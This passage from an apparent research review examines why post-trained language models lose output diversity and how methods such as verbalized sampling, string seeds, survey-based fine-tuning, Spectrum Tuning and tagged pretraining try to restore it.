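Both explanations seem partly right. If the chat markers were the whole cause, the model trained and used without them (last row) would be as varied as the model in the second row. It came close on WritingPrompts, but recovered less than a third of the difference on the everyday stories and even less on another set of stories. On two sets of ordinary questions, it matched or beat the second-row model. It is also the most promising model for developers, because it was more varied than the model with chat markers on all three sets of stories and better at maths.

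### Temperature and the ranking of tokens

Raising the temperature is the simplest way to get more variety, but Yun and colleagues found that it increased variety much less with the chat template than without it. The Olmo 3 study allows only a rough comparison of scale, because it varied the settings for the base model alone. Going from the recommended settings to a temperature of 0.6 reduced the base model's variety by 11%, while Think's SFT reduced it by 62%. The short-story tests, where temperature barely affected Olmo 3 after preference training, also suggest that ordinary temperatures cannot restore the variety lost in training.

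Banayeeanzade and colleagues trace the limit to two faults they found in the token probabilities of 14 models. First, the models do not always rank usable tokens above unusable ones, so any rule that keeps only the top-ranked tokens must either discard good options or admit bad ones. Second, even when the ranking is right, a few tokens have most of the probability, and raising the temperature enough to spread it more evenly among them also makes the many unlikely, bad tokens more probable.

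Small losses at each step add up over a long answer. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove this for an idealized model in which all the valid tokens rank first and probability falls by a constant factor from each rank to the next. If the temperature is low enough to make almost every answer valid, the share of valid answers that the model effectively uses is at most about

(1/2)^m

where m is the number of steps at which it has a real choice. With ten such steps, it uses less than one in a thousand of its valid answers. Real probabilities only roughly follow this pattern, so the formula explains the trend but does not predict a particular model's variety. Olmo 3's Instruct model showed the trend when asked for random digits. The more digits it had to write, the more variety it lost at a given level of validity.

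To find out how much variety a better sampler could recover, the researchers tested candidate tokens one at a time. They added each token to the unfinished text, let the model complete the answer in the most likely way, and used an AI judge to check whether the result was valid. They then sampled only from the tokens that passed. For the usual sampling methods, they chose the settings that gave the most variety while keeping at least 80% of answers valid.

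| Sampling method | Average embedding distance |
|---|---|
| Only tokens that passed the test | 0.40 |
| Top-k (a fixed number of the most likely tokens) | 0.33 |
| Min-p | 0.29 |
| Top-p | 0.25 |
| No filter | 0.25 |

The results varied widely between prompts, with standard deviations of 0.11 to 0.15. The improvement is still notable because the test filtered only the first two tokens of each answer. The test is useful only as a diagnostic, since it requires generating a full answer for the judge to evaluate for every candidate token. It also does not show which stage of training produced the faults.

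In one case, Banayeeanzade and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to name a random US state, and at each step gave the sampler the number of valid tokens, but not their identities. With only that number and the right temperature, the sampler produced every state equally often and nothing else. The model had ranked all the valid continuations above all the invalid ones. Standard sampling rules missed many of the valid ones because they lacked the information to put the cutoff in the right place.

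## Verbalized sampling and other prompts that bring variety back

A model asked for a joke about coffee in five separate conversations may tell the same joke five times. In verbalized sampling, the user instead asks once for five jokes and the probability of each, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. Zhang and colleagues (not the team that built NoveltyBench) proposed the method in October 2025. They argue that, without any change to the model, it brings back much of the variety that post-training seems to remove.

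### One joke, a list or a distribution

The standard verbalized sampling prompt tells the model to write five responses, each with a text and a numeric probability, and to sample them at random from the full distribution. A variant limits the responses to those with a probability below 0.10. In tests, lowering this threshold made the answers more varied.

To compare this prompt with simpler ones, they consider a completely collapsed model, which always gives the same reply to the same prompt:

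- **Asked for one joke,** it tells everyone the same joke.
- **Asked for five jokes,** it always writes the same list. A program that picks from the list at random will use each joke a fifth of the time.
- **Asked for five jokes with probabilities,** it again writes the same list, but the program can now use common jokes more often than rare ones.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the third kind of request can reproduce the base model's distribution even if the model has collapsed in this way, but the proof assumes that the model lists every possible answer with the right probability. If each stated probability is off by at most ε, then so is each answer's probability in the final distribution, but only experiments can show how large ε is.

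In NoveltyBench's in-context regeneration, the user keeps asking for a different answer in one conversation, but every user can still get the same first answer. Picking from the model's list at random, outside the model, avoids this problem. Users then get different answers even if the list never changes, but someone who just reads the first joke on the list gets no benefit.

Using the stated probabilities reduces variety. If five jokes have probabilities of 0.40, 0.30, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, picking jokes by probability gives an effective number of 3.5, while ignoring the probabilities gives 5. The probabilities are useful for making the mix more realistic. For poems, stories and jokes, Zhang and colleagues ignored the probabilities and counted all answers equally, collecting 30 for each prompt, five per reply. Any advantage over a plain list in those tests must therefore come from how the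 request changed what the model wrote.

### Typicality bias

Zhang and colleagues trace mode collapse to the ratings used in preference training. Psychologists have found that people prefer text that is familiar and easy to process. If raters choose the more familiar of two equally good answers, training will make that answer more likely. Zhang and colleagues call this typicality bias, and measure how familiar an answer is by its probability under the base model. The reward is then

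r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

Here r_true is the answer's real merit, α is the strength of the bias, and ε(x) is noise that is the same for every answer to a prompt. In its ideal result, preference training multiplies π_ref by exp(r/β). The bias term contributes exp((α/β) log π_ref), which equals π_ref^(α/β), and the noise cancels out. The result is

π\*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ · exp( r_true(x, y) / β ), with γ = 1 + α/β

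The last factor is the same for all equally good answers, so their probabilities are proportional to π_ref^γ. Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which shifts probability from rare answers to common ones.

Suppose a base model tells three equally good jokes with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and γ is 3. Cubing these probabilities gives 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, and dividing each cube by their sum gives 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. The effective number of jokes therefore falls from 2.6 to 1.6. Applying a temperature of one third to whole jokes instead of tokens would have the same effect.

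To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness scores, the answer to which a base model gave a higher probability tended to get the higher helpfulness score. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. Moving from one standard deviation below average typicality to one above raised an answer's chance of getting the higher helpfulness score by 17 to 19 percentage points.

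In four other preference datasets, the preferred answer was the more likely one about 54% to 62% of the time. Those comparisons did not match answers for correctness, and GPT-4 supplied the ratings in one dataset. Even in HelpSteer, two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or completeness, so part of the measured bias may be a reasonable preference for better writing.

The estimates of α need rescaling before they can go into the formula for γ, because the test used the average log-probability per token and the formula uses the total for the whole answer. For a 100-token answer, an α of 0.57 in the test corresponds to 0.0057 in the formula. γ would then be 1.06 with β = 0.1, which is almost no narrowing, and 6.7 with β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting. The bias seems real, but whether it causes a collapse depends heavily on the training setup.

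The theory also predicts that an assistant will favour whichever of several equally good answers its base model already favoured. Results on random numbers do not fit this prediction well, since Ansari found that a base model's preferences did not predict which numbers would gain probability after post-training. Typicality bias may be one of several causes of the loss of variety.

### Results on poems, stories and jokes

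Zhang and colleagues tested verbalized sampling on models from several companies, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1. On creative writing, it produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety, measured by embedding distance, as asking for one answer at a time.

One prompt asked for a story beginning "Without a goodbye". In all three published examples from ordinary prompting, a woman named Elara has vanished and her side of the bed is cold. The three from verbalized sampling are about an email from a friend who has moved to Patagonia, the last star in the universe going out, and a DJ who collapses mid-song.

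People also found the answers more varied. For each type of writing, 30 people rated 90 pairs of texts on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| | One answer at a time | Plain list | Verbalized sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Asking for a plain list without probabilities produced 93% of the improvement on jokes, but only 35% on poems and 6% on stories. For short answers, asking for several at once seems to matter much more than asking for probabilities.

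Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much variety as smaller ones. Lists and standard verbalized sampling both lowered writing quality somewhat, as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but less in larger models. Two variants avoided this problem and improved quality in the larger models. In one, the model reasons before it writes its list, and in the other it writes several lists in the same conversation. Higher temperatures increased variety further.

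### Variety after each stage of training

If a prompt can restore variety to a post-trained model, post-training cannot have erased all of it. Zhang and colleagues tested this on poems with the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 models, which start from a Llama 3.1 base model. The base model's diversity score was 45.4%.

| Tulu 3 70B | One poem at a time | Verbalized sampling |
|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 20.8% | about 30% |
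| After preference training | 10.8% | about 30% |

After preference training, the model kept 23.8% of the base model's diversity when asked for one poem at a time, and 66.8% with verbalized sampling. Preference training halved the diversity of single answers but hardly changed the diversity with verbalized sampling, so on this task it seems to have suppressed diversity rather than removed it. Some of the loss from SFT remained with every prompt tested and may be harder to undo.

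These figures also limit how much of the lost diversity typicality bias can explain, because about 71% of the drop under ordinary prompting happened during SFT, before the model had seen any preference ratings. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that SFT can reduce diversity too, but their formula does not cover that stage.

Verbalized sampling nearly tripled the variety of the Tulu model's poems. Karouzos and colleagues, who did not try this prompt, concluded from Olmo 3 that changes at the time of use cannot repair the loss of diversity on their own. The Tulu result shows that this is too strong as a general claim. Both studies still found some lasting loss, since a third of the base model's diversity did not return with Tulu. The Olmo models were also a tenth of the Tulu model's size, so verbalized sampling might help them less.

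The 66.8% figure compares only how varied the poems were, so the poems themselves may differ from those the base model would have written. It also doesn't account for quality. If some of the base model's variety came from bad poems, the share of useful variety recovered could be higher than two thirds.

### Do the probabilities help?

Liu and colleagues tested verbalized sampling against a plain request to list every answer the model could think of, and found that it did about as well or worse. They scored each set of answers by adding up the quality of the distinct ones, as a percentage of the highest possible total. These are the scores for 200 answers to each of NoveltyBench's curated prompts:

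| Request | Llama 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| List all answers, in the user's message | 26.1% | 24.8% |
| The same, with probabilities | 23.8% | 19.6% |
| List all answers, in the system prompt | 24.6% | 16.9% |
| The same, with probabilities | 25.5% | 17.5% |

The last row is closest to the prompt that Zhang and colleagues recommend. In that row, asking for probabilities helped slightly, but asking in the user's message made results worse, especially with GPT-4o. GPT-4o's results depended even more on where the request appeared.

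Results were also mixed on 23 simpler questions with a fixed set of answers, such as the days of the week. After 50 answers, adding probabilities to the user's message raised Llama's coverage from 88.6% to 89.8% but lowered GPT-4o's from 89.8% to 84.3%. With enough answers, both models covered more than 90% of the possibilities using either request.

These results make it doubtful that probabilities are needed to get variety from a list. The probabilities may still be useful, because the score rises with the number of good answers covered but not when common answers are used more often. The test also used only one small model and one from 2024, while Zhang and colleagues saw the largest gains in more capable models.

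In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues found that verbalized sampling had a modest advantage over plain lists. They had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash write 1,000 competition maths questions with each method, then trained small models on the questions, with solutions from another model. Without this training, the small models' average accuracy on three maths tests was 32.8%. Repetitive questions, written one at a time, lowered it to 30.6%, while plain lists raised it to 34.3% and verbalized sampling to 36.1%. Writing several lists in one conversation raised it further, to 37.5%.

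Tests by other researchers in 2026 mostly confirm that the method increases variety, but they don't show that asking for probabilities is the reason. Tan and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote much more varied teaching materials with the method than with a plain prompt. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) used the version with several lists to generate test cases for AI agents that operate computers. This version produced more varied cases than separate requests did, and the most capable models improved the most. Neither comparison isolated the effect of asking for probabilities.

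Lists also have drawbacks. Liu and colleagues found that answers to the curated prompts were about a third as long when a model listed everything it could think of as when it gave one answer. When asked for two answers at a time on the WildChat prompts, a randomly chosen open model gave 18.3 different answers out of 50. Both that number and the quality of the answers fell between the results for single answers and for full lists.

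### The model's own distribution, or a skill at listing?

Zhang and colleagues describe the stated probabilities as an approximation of what the model learned before post-training. The model may instead be using learned facts about how common things are to write plausible percentages, without any access to the base model's distribution. The difference matters for the claim that verbalized sampling recovers the base model's variety, though it hardly matters to someone who wants ideas for a story.

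Their most direct evidence comes from a test with US states. They asked Claude Sonnet 4 for a probability distribution over all 50, averaged ten replies and compared the result with how often each state appears in RedPajama, a public collection of training text. The KL divergence was 0.12, which in natural logarithms is about the distance between a fair coin and one that lands heads 74% of the time. When asked for one state at a time, the model kept naming the same few, such as California and Texas.

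However, a model that has learned that California is written about more than Wyoming could produce similar figures, so this result fits both explanations. RedPajama is also only a stand-in for Claude's training text. A stronger test would compare an open model's stated probabilities with how often its base model gives each answer.

Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o described distributions much more accurately than it sampled from them. They gave it five target distributions, such as 70% A and 30% B. With eight prompts that asked for one outcome at a time, the average distance from the target was between 0.43 and 0.52, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1. It fell to 0.03 when the model wrote either a list of outcomes or the probabilities. But the prompt had stated the target, so the model only had to copy it. The result shows that the model understood the instruction, but it doesn't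 measure what remains of the model's original distribution.

When no target is given, different models produce different distributions. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, asked nine open models to state how likely a traveller was to choose each of 300 US airports. When asked repeatedly, a single model soon settled on the same few favourites. But the Jensen–Shannon divergence between Llama models of different sizes was 0.36 to 0.50, and they picked the same five favourites in fewer than 13% of cases. Changing the traveller or the wording of the prompt had a smaller effect, with divergences of 0.13 to 0.33.

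Models in one family probably learned from similar text, so this disagreement is a reason to doubt that stated probabilities directly copy patterns in the training data. The lists also leave out many rare answers. For a traveller leaving Indianapolis, Llama 3.3 70B gave some probability to 19 airports in one reply, and to only 32 in 20 replies combined.

Jang and colleagues' work on opinion surveys suggests that the distribution a model describes and the single answers it gives partly share a source, but it does not show that the description is the base model's distribution. They had models answer each question many times in the role of different people, while shuffling the options and rewording the question. For Qwen3-8B, this reduced the distance between the pooled answers and the described distribution from 0.507 to 0.291. The pooled answers were farther from an even split (0.360), so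 the variation in prompts did more than add noise. However, GPT-4o's errors in describing the distribution of answers to a survey question were almost unrelated to its errors in answering it (a correlation of 0.008). This could happen even if the descriptions and answers come from the same knowledge, because a collapsed answer's error depends mostly on which option the model picks.

Small models may not be able to state useful probabilities. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters on standard statistical distributions. In five of six families, it named the distribution and its parameters correctly at least 90% of the time. But verbalized sampling reduced its error only from 0.589 to 0.518, because the probabilities it wrote were as inaccurate as its samples. Zhang and colleagues warn that the method depends on a model's ability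 to estimate probabilities and follow complex instructions.

### Are the answers more like people's?

A model that recovered its base model's distribution exactly could still differ from people. Some states appear on the web far more often than others, but people asked to name a state might choose the one they live in. The Tulu experiment had no human poems for comparison, so it shows only how much of the base model's variety returned.

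Zhang and colleagues compared models directly with people, using PersuasionForGood, a collection of 1,017 conversations between paid online participants. In each, one person tried to persuade the other to donate up to $2 of their pay to Save the Children. The researchers had models play the person being persuaded, using the original participants' personal details, while GPT-4.1 played the persuader. At each turn, the model being tested wrote several possible replies with probabilities, and a program chose one to continue the conversation.

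Across 200 test conversations, the distribution of simulated donations was closer to the human one than when the model wrote a single reply at each turn. Larger models and reasoning models improved the most. GPT-4.1 matched a smaller Llama model that the researchers had trained on real conversations from the dataset, and DeepSeek-R1 came closer than the Llama model to the median human donation. Some simulated participants also changed their minds. One who was worried about rent offered 10 cents, then decided to keep the full $2 for groceries.

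The simulation matched people's language less closely than it matched how much they gave. Its replies came close to human levels of variety in wording and meaning, but they scored as harder to read than what people wrote on a standard readability formula.

Jang and colleagues compared GPT-4o with a much larger group of people, using 100 questions from the Pew Research Center's US opinion surveys, each with a five-point scale. In the usual method, GPT-4o answered each question once in the role of each of 100 people with different demographic details. To match the real distribution, 46% of the combined answers would have had to move to another option. Much of the mismatch came from repetition. When the researchers asked the same question 50 times with the same persona, the answer was the same every time in 57% of the question-persona combinations they tested.

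Describing the distribution in a single reply, without personas, reduced the distance to 0.22, which was statistically indistinguishable from verbalized sampling. On the 25 questions that GPT-4o described worst, it did better than using personas (0.34 against 0.49). Shuffling the options and rewording the questions also reduced the persona method's distance, but only to 0.36. In nine tasks that compare models with human behaviour, *BehaviorBench* (2026) similarly found that stated distributions tended to be more accurate than ones built from simulated individuals.

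These results are better than a gain in variety alone, because the model had to put more weight on the answers that more people gave. But a distance of 0.22 is still substantial, and describing what a population thinks is a different task from producing varied answers by default.

### A random string as a seed

With verbalized sampling, a person or program must choose from the list. Misaki and Akiba instead prompt the model to make the choice itself. In their method, String Seed of Thought, the model writes a random string and then uses it to select an answer.

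Suppose the model must choose between rock, paper and scissors, numbered 0, 1 and 2, and it writes "kQ7". Computers store these characters as the numbers 107, 81 and 55, which add up to 243. Dividing 243 by 3 leaves a remainder of 0, so the model plays rock. In the reasoning that Misaki and Akiba examined, DeepSeek-R1 mostly used this method when the options were equally likely. When the options had different probabilities, it often used a more complex calculation that also depended on the order of the characters.

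A longer string helps because it draws on more of the randomness in the sampling software. When a model names a move directly, a single token can decide the result, and one option may have nearly all the probability. A string contains many tokens, and a preference for certain characters partly cancels out in the sum. If the characters are independent, the error in choosing evenly among M options is at most

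(√(M − 1) / 2) · Π 2dᵢ

where dᵢ is the distance of character i's remainder from an even spread. With three options and a distance of 0.25 for every character, each extra character halves the limit. After ten characters it is below 0.001. Misaki and Akiba give a separate proof for strings in which each character depends on the earlier ones.

With the string, DeepSeek-R1 came close to a real random number generator. When it chose among nine options of unequal probability, the string reduced its Jensen–Shannon divergence from 0.138 to 0.018, compared with 0.014 for the generator over the same number of draws. Misaki and Akiba also had a model play rock-paper-scissors against ten programs built to exploit patterns. The programs could see every earlier move, but the model could not. With the string, the model's average score over 100 games was close to zero. When it was only told to play randomly,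 its moves had patterns that the programs could exploit.

Models with fewer than about 8 billion parameters often get the method's arithmetic wrong. A model may also take a shortcut, such as using only the first character, which brings the bias back. In a separate test, a 32-billion-parameter model produced more evenly spread numbers when it reasoned for longer.

For open questions, such as what to name a horse, the model can only use the string to choose among options it generates. DeepSeek-R1 scored higher on NoveltyBench with this method, which shows that it could generate more acceptable answers than it usually gave. The string contains no information about how popular each answer is, so the model's answers may be as varied as a human group's but include unusual ones too often.

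## Fine-tuning on human answers, and other changes to the model

A model trained on people's answers can learn how common each answer is. Skobelev and colleagues tried this with four small assistants, two Gemma and two Qwen3.5 models, using three opinion surveys and a collection of human-written programs.

### Training on survey answers

Two of the surveys, the General Social Survey and the American National Election Studies, cover the United States. For the third, the World Values Survey, the study used data from 22 countries. The researchers sorted respondents into groups of at least 60 by characteristics such as age, sex, region and education. They gave the model a description of a group, a question and a list of lettered options, and recorded the probability it gave each letter. They then compared these probabilities with the real respondents' answers.

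Before training, three of the four models were much less varied than people. These are the median collision ratios, R:

| Model | General Social Survey | World Values Survey | Election Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.11 | 2.42 | 2.05 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.28 | 2.92 | 2.53 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.61 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.99 | 1.04 | 1.10 |

After training on all the available answers, all 12 medians were between 0.99 and 1.02, where 1 is the human level. About 3,000 answers were enough to bring them all within 10% of that level. The training adjusted less than 1% of each model's parameters. Training on fewer answers could move a median away from the human level. On the General Social Survey, Qwen3.5-2B's median rose from 0.99 to 2.22 before it recovered.

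A model can have an R near 1 and still distribute its answers differently from people. Before training, Qwen3.5-2B was about as concentrated as people on all three surveys, but for a typical question and group, it put at least 32% of its probability on the wrong options. Full training cut this share to between 6% and 11% across the four models and three surveys, so the models learned which answers people give as well as how concentrated those answers are.

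Those figures compare the models partly with people whose answers were in the training data. For respondents the models had not trained on, the median ratios were still 1.01 to 1.05. However, the questions were the same as in training, so the study does not show that the models would match people on a new question.

### Why training can leave too much variety or too little

Skobelev and colleagues also worked out what determines R when a model learns from a limited sample of human answers. Suppose that many copies of a model each train on a different sample. Their average collision ratio is

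E[R] = 1 + [ variance + squared bias + 2 Σ p(a) b(a) ] / C(p)

Here p(a) is the share of people who give answer a, C(p) is the human collision probability, and b(a) is the average probability the copies give a, minus p(a). Variance measures how much the copies differ, and squared bias is Σ b(a)². Neither can be negative, so neither can lower R. The last term, alignment with the target, is positive when the copies put too much weight on popular answers and negative when they put too much on rare ones.

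The ten people who named colours (four blue, three red, two green, one yellow) have a C(p) of 0.30. Three imaginary sets of copies show how each term works:

| What the copies do | Variance | Squared bias | Alignment | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each repeats the answer of one random person | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 3.33 |
| All say blue 70% of the time and red 30% | 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 1.93 |
| All say each colour 25% of the time | 0 | 0.05 | −0.10 | 0.83 |

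In the first row, the copies together name colours in the same proportions as the people, so there is no bias, but each copy only ever gives one answer. Too little data can therefore make a model repetitive without biasing it towards any particular answer. In the last row, the negative alignment outweighs the squared bias, and the copies vary too much.

To measure the three terms, the researchers trained 20,000 tiny models on two artificial languages whose true probabilities they knew. In one language, the models started from random settings, and their output varied far too much (R of about 0.24). With very little training data, their output still varied too much, but with more data most models became too repetitive, because variance and squared bias outweighed the negative alignment. Something similar may have happened to Qwen3.5-2B on the surveys. Confirming this would require training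 the model repeatedly on different samples of the survey data.

### A limit on the error, and how loose it is

The researchers also prove a limit on how far a model's collision probability can be from the human one:

|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p‖q)

Here p is the distribution of human answers and q the model's. The proof compares two independent human answers with two independent model answers. A collision means that the two answers in a pair match, so its probability can differ between people and the model by at most the total variation distance between the distributions of human and model pairs. By Pinsker's inequality, that distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence between those distributions. Because the answers are independent, this divergence is twice KL(p‖q), so the collision probabilities differ by at most √KL(p‖q).

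The limit is loose. Suppose a model outputs blue 50% of the time, red 30%, green 15% and yellow 5%. Its KL divergence from the ten people is 0.038, so its collision probability may differ from theirs by up to 0.19, which allows any R from 0.35 to 1.65. The actual difference is 0.065, a third of the limit, and R is 1.22.

The differences for the fully trained survey models were also well below the limit. Their median KL divergences of 0.012 to 0.045 put the limit at 0.11 to 0.21, while the actual median differences were 0.018 to 0.031. Before training, the median divergence was as high as 8.2. The limit is uninformative when the divergence exceeds 1, because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

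Long answers reach that point quickly, because the divergence adds up over tokens. At an average of 0.01 per token, the limit is 1 after 100 tokens. The theorem guarantees that a near-perfect imitation of people would have the right variety, but it guarantees little about a story or program from a model whose imitation is only good.

### Human programs

The programs came from CodeNet, a collection of entries to programming contests. Two complete programs rarely match exactly, so Skobelev and colleagues compared their structure. They turned each program into a tree of its grammatical parts, ignored variable names and constants, and counted the edits needed to turn one tree into the other:

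similarity = 1 − edits / (total number of nodes in the two trees)

For example, two accepted solutions to one problem had 34 nodes each and differed by two edits, so their similarity was 1 − 2/68, or 0.97. Average similarity then replaces collision probability in R. Each model wrote 32 programs per problem.

| Model | R before | R after | Programs that parse, before | Programs that parse, after |
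|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.04 | 0.97 | 94.8% | 91.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.64 | 0.97 | 99.0% | 91.5% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.74 | 0.92 | 43.1% | 67.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.84 | 1.00 | 13.5% | 89.7% |

The two Qwen models started out more varied than people and became less varied, while Gemma 3 4B became more varied. Gemma 2 2B stayed close to the human level.

The Qwen models' extra variety may not have been useful. The human programs had all passed the contests' tests, but the models' programs only had to parse, meaning that Python could read them, so faulty programs could count as variety. Before training, most of the Qwen models' programs did not parse, and the ratios leave those out. Qwen3.5-4B also wrote out its reasoning by default, and the limit of 1,024 tokens probably cut off many of its programs.

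### Restored variety or new learning?

These experiments show that training on human answers can give an assistant the right spread of answers. They don't show that the model still had that spread before this training, because the training data contained the missing answers, and a model that had lost them could have relearned them.

The models changed quickly, which is weak evidence that their variety had been suppressed rather than lost. On the General Social Survey, 3,000 answers are only about eight for each of the 376 questions, too few to teach a model the views of every group. But the models may just have learned to be less certain about every question. The share of probability they put on the wrong options kept falling as the training data grew towards millions of answers, which suggests that they learned how widely to spread their probability well before they learned which options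 to put it on.

A better test is whether training on some tasks brings back variety on others. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) trained models on more than 40 sources of varied data, including opinion surveys, poems and random draws. Each training example describes a source and then lists several of its outputs in random order, and the model learns to predict the outputs. For the first output, the model has only the description, so it does best by spreading its probability over everything that fits. For later outputs, it can adjust to the ones already listed.

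The researchers then compared the models' answers with target distributions from seven other datasets, most of them made up of human responses. The average Jensen–Shannon divergence was 0.228 for ordinary assistants, 0.083 for base models and 0.069 for base models after Spectrum Tuning. Assistants that received Spectrum Tuning also averaged 0.069.

That is stronger evidence of recovery than the survey experiments provide, because the training did not include the test datasets. The assistants must have had some usable knowledge of how those answers vary. Some of the improvement could still have come from related data, since the training data also included opinion surveys.

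A second test, which had no human baseline, counted the different valid answers in 100 attempts on 22 tasks. The prompt contained only a description of the task, and a program could check the answers.

| | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen3 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| After Spectrum Tuning | 40.5 | 32.2 | 37.4 |
| Better of the base model and assistant | 6.2 | 10.1 | 24.0 |

The assistants' answers were mostly valid but repetitive, while fewer than 20% of the base models' answers were valid. The base models did much better when the prompt included three examples as well as the description, averaging 44.2 different valid answers compared with 49.2 after Spectrum Tuning. Much of Spectrum Tuning's advantage over base models therefore comes from following a description without examples.

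The tuned models are not a replacement for assistants. On general ability tests, they did about as well as base models and generally worse than assistants. On requests from Infinity-Chat, they did not give a larger number of distinct valid answers than base models did, and they often didn't follow instructions about length.

### Protecting variety during training

Developers can also try to prevent the loss of diversity. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) did this by separating the choice of what to write about from the writing. The researchers pretrained small models on text with short tags, such as "LOCATION: Baghdad", before each passage. During SFT, tags also preceded each example answer, but the models were almost never trained to predict them, so the narrow range of topics in the examples had little effect on the choice of tags.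 In use, the model writes its own tags and then an answer that fits them.

The researchers measured variety in stories that began "Once upon a time". An AI judge labelled features such as location, genre and the main character's name, and the score was the average entropy of the labels. For the largest model, with 2.5 billion parameters, the scores were:

| Version | Variety score |
|---|---|
| Base model | 8.56 |
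| Ordinary SFT | 6.88 |
| SFT with protected tags | 8.30 |
| The same model, without writing tags first | 7.01 |

The tags prevented about 85% of the loss, while accuracy on general knowledge and reasoning tests stayed about the same. The last two rows come from the same model parameters. Without the tags, the model was almost as repetitive as after ordinary SFT, even though it could produce far more varied stories with them. The comparison was with the base model, not with people, and the score may overstate the method's benefit because the tags cover some of the same features as the judge's labels.

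In a separate experiment, Springer and colleagues changed only the range of topics or character types in about 200,000 training stories. After ordinary SFT, a narrower range of examples produced a narrower range of stories. Several things changed at once in the Olmo 3 results, so this experiment is more direct evidence that narrow training examples make a model's output narrower. With protected tags, the range of examples had much less effect.

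The tags worked only if the model had also seen them in pretraining. Springer and colleagues conclude that post-training alone cannot recover this effect, but their conclusion applies to their own method, which uses ordinary example answers in post-training. Spectrum Tuning restored variety to assistants that had already been post-trained, using training data chosen for its variety.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, gave a model several different good answers to each training prompt. (The method has no connection with the PRISM questions used to test Olmo 3.) They also added random noise to the model's internal representation of certain special tokens, both in training and in use, so that the model could learn to give different answers for different noise. To test the method, they had models write 30 stories for each of 100 prompts and used AI judges to score quality out of 100.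 These are the results for Qwen2.5 7B on Reddit story prompts:

| Method | Diversity | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 30.2 | 36.1 |
| Verbalized sampling | 42.1 | 42.3 |
| Ordinary SFT | 30.9 | 43.7 |
| PRISM without noise | 40.1 | 41.8 |
| PRISM | 41.4 | 51.0 |

Verbalized sampling, which requires no training, produced slightly more diverse stories than PRISM, but PRISM's stories were of higher quality. Most of PRISM's diversity came from training on varied answers, while the noise mainly improved quality. The experiment did not compare the diversity of PRISM's stories with that of human stories.

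### Changing parameters without training

*CreativityNeuro* (Schapiro, Park and colleagues, 2026) looked for parameters that matter more for prompts such as "Surprise me" than for prompts such as "Be precise". It scored each parameter by multiplying its size by the strength of the signal it receives, then enlarged those that ranked near the top for the creative prompts but not for the others. For comparison, it also tested activation steering, which leaves the parameters unchanged but adds a fixed vector to the model's internal signals as it writes.

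On the test that asks for ten unrelated nouns, each model's ten most-used words made up an average of 25.5% of its output. The share fell to 15.3% with CreativityNeuro and 18.9% with activation steering. Neither method trained the models on new answers, so the models must already have been capable of the wider range of words, which supports the view that the variety was suppressed.

The effect was smaller on longer answers. On the alternative uses test, similarity between a model's answers fell by 2.4% with CreativityNeuro and 6.6% with activation steering. For game-show challenges, it fell by 5.5% and 3.0%, respectively. CreativityNeuro also lowered scores on a general knowledge test by an average of 3.1 percentage points.

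Scores from 9,297 people provided the scale for the noun test, and another 720 people rated the longer answers, but neither group served as a baseline for variety. The raters found CreativityNeuro's uses for objects more original and surprising, but less useful.

Zhang, Wang and Soh (2026), in *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, put the base model's original parameters back into selected layers (successive stages of computation) of the assistant. They report that this substantially increased diversity while keeping quality high in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, on creative writing, open questions and reasoning. This suggests that much of the loss of diversity depends on particular layers. It does not show that the assistant's own parameters still contained the lost diversity, because the increase could have come from the restored parameters.

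### Base models and people on Reddit

Restoring a base model's variety would restore human variety only if the base model matched people to begin with. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* that base models come close. They describe a base model as a mixture of the many people whose text it learned from, and a conversation as narrowing down which of them might be speaking. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) also favour base models for imitating people in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*.

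Kang and colleagues took 1,024 Reddit threads and had each model write eight versions of a user's next comment. They also tested "tandem" systems, in which a base model writes several candidate comments and an assistant chooses one without changing it.

| Model | Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) | Similarity in meaning | Vendi score, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B, base | 0.015 | 0.488 | 6.20 |
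| Mistral 24B, assistant | 0.079 | 0.556 | 5.08 |
| Qwen3-14B, base | 0.012 | 0.477 | 6.35 |
| Qwen3-14B, assistant | 0.314 | 0.652 | 3.33 |
| Tandem: Mistral base, Qwen3-14B chooses | 0.024 | 0.513 | 5.44 |
| Tandem: Qwen3-14B base, Qwen3-14B chooses | 0.034 | 0.504 | 5.57 |

In the Reddit results, all six base models gave more varied answers than the assistant versions of the same models on all three measures. The true gap is probably larger, because the researchers removed exact duplicates before measuring.

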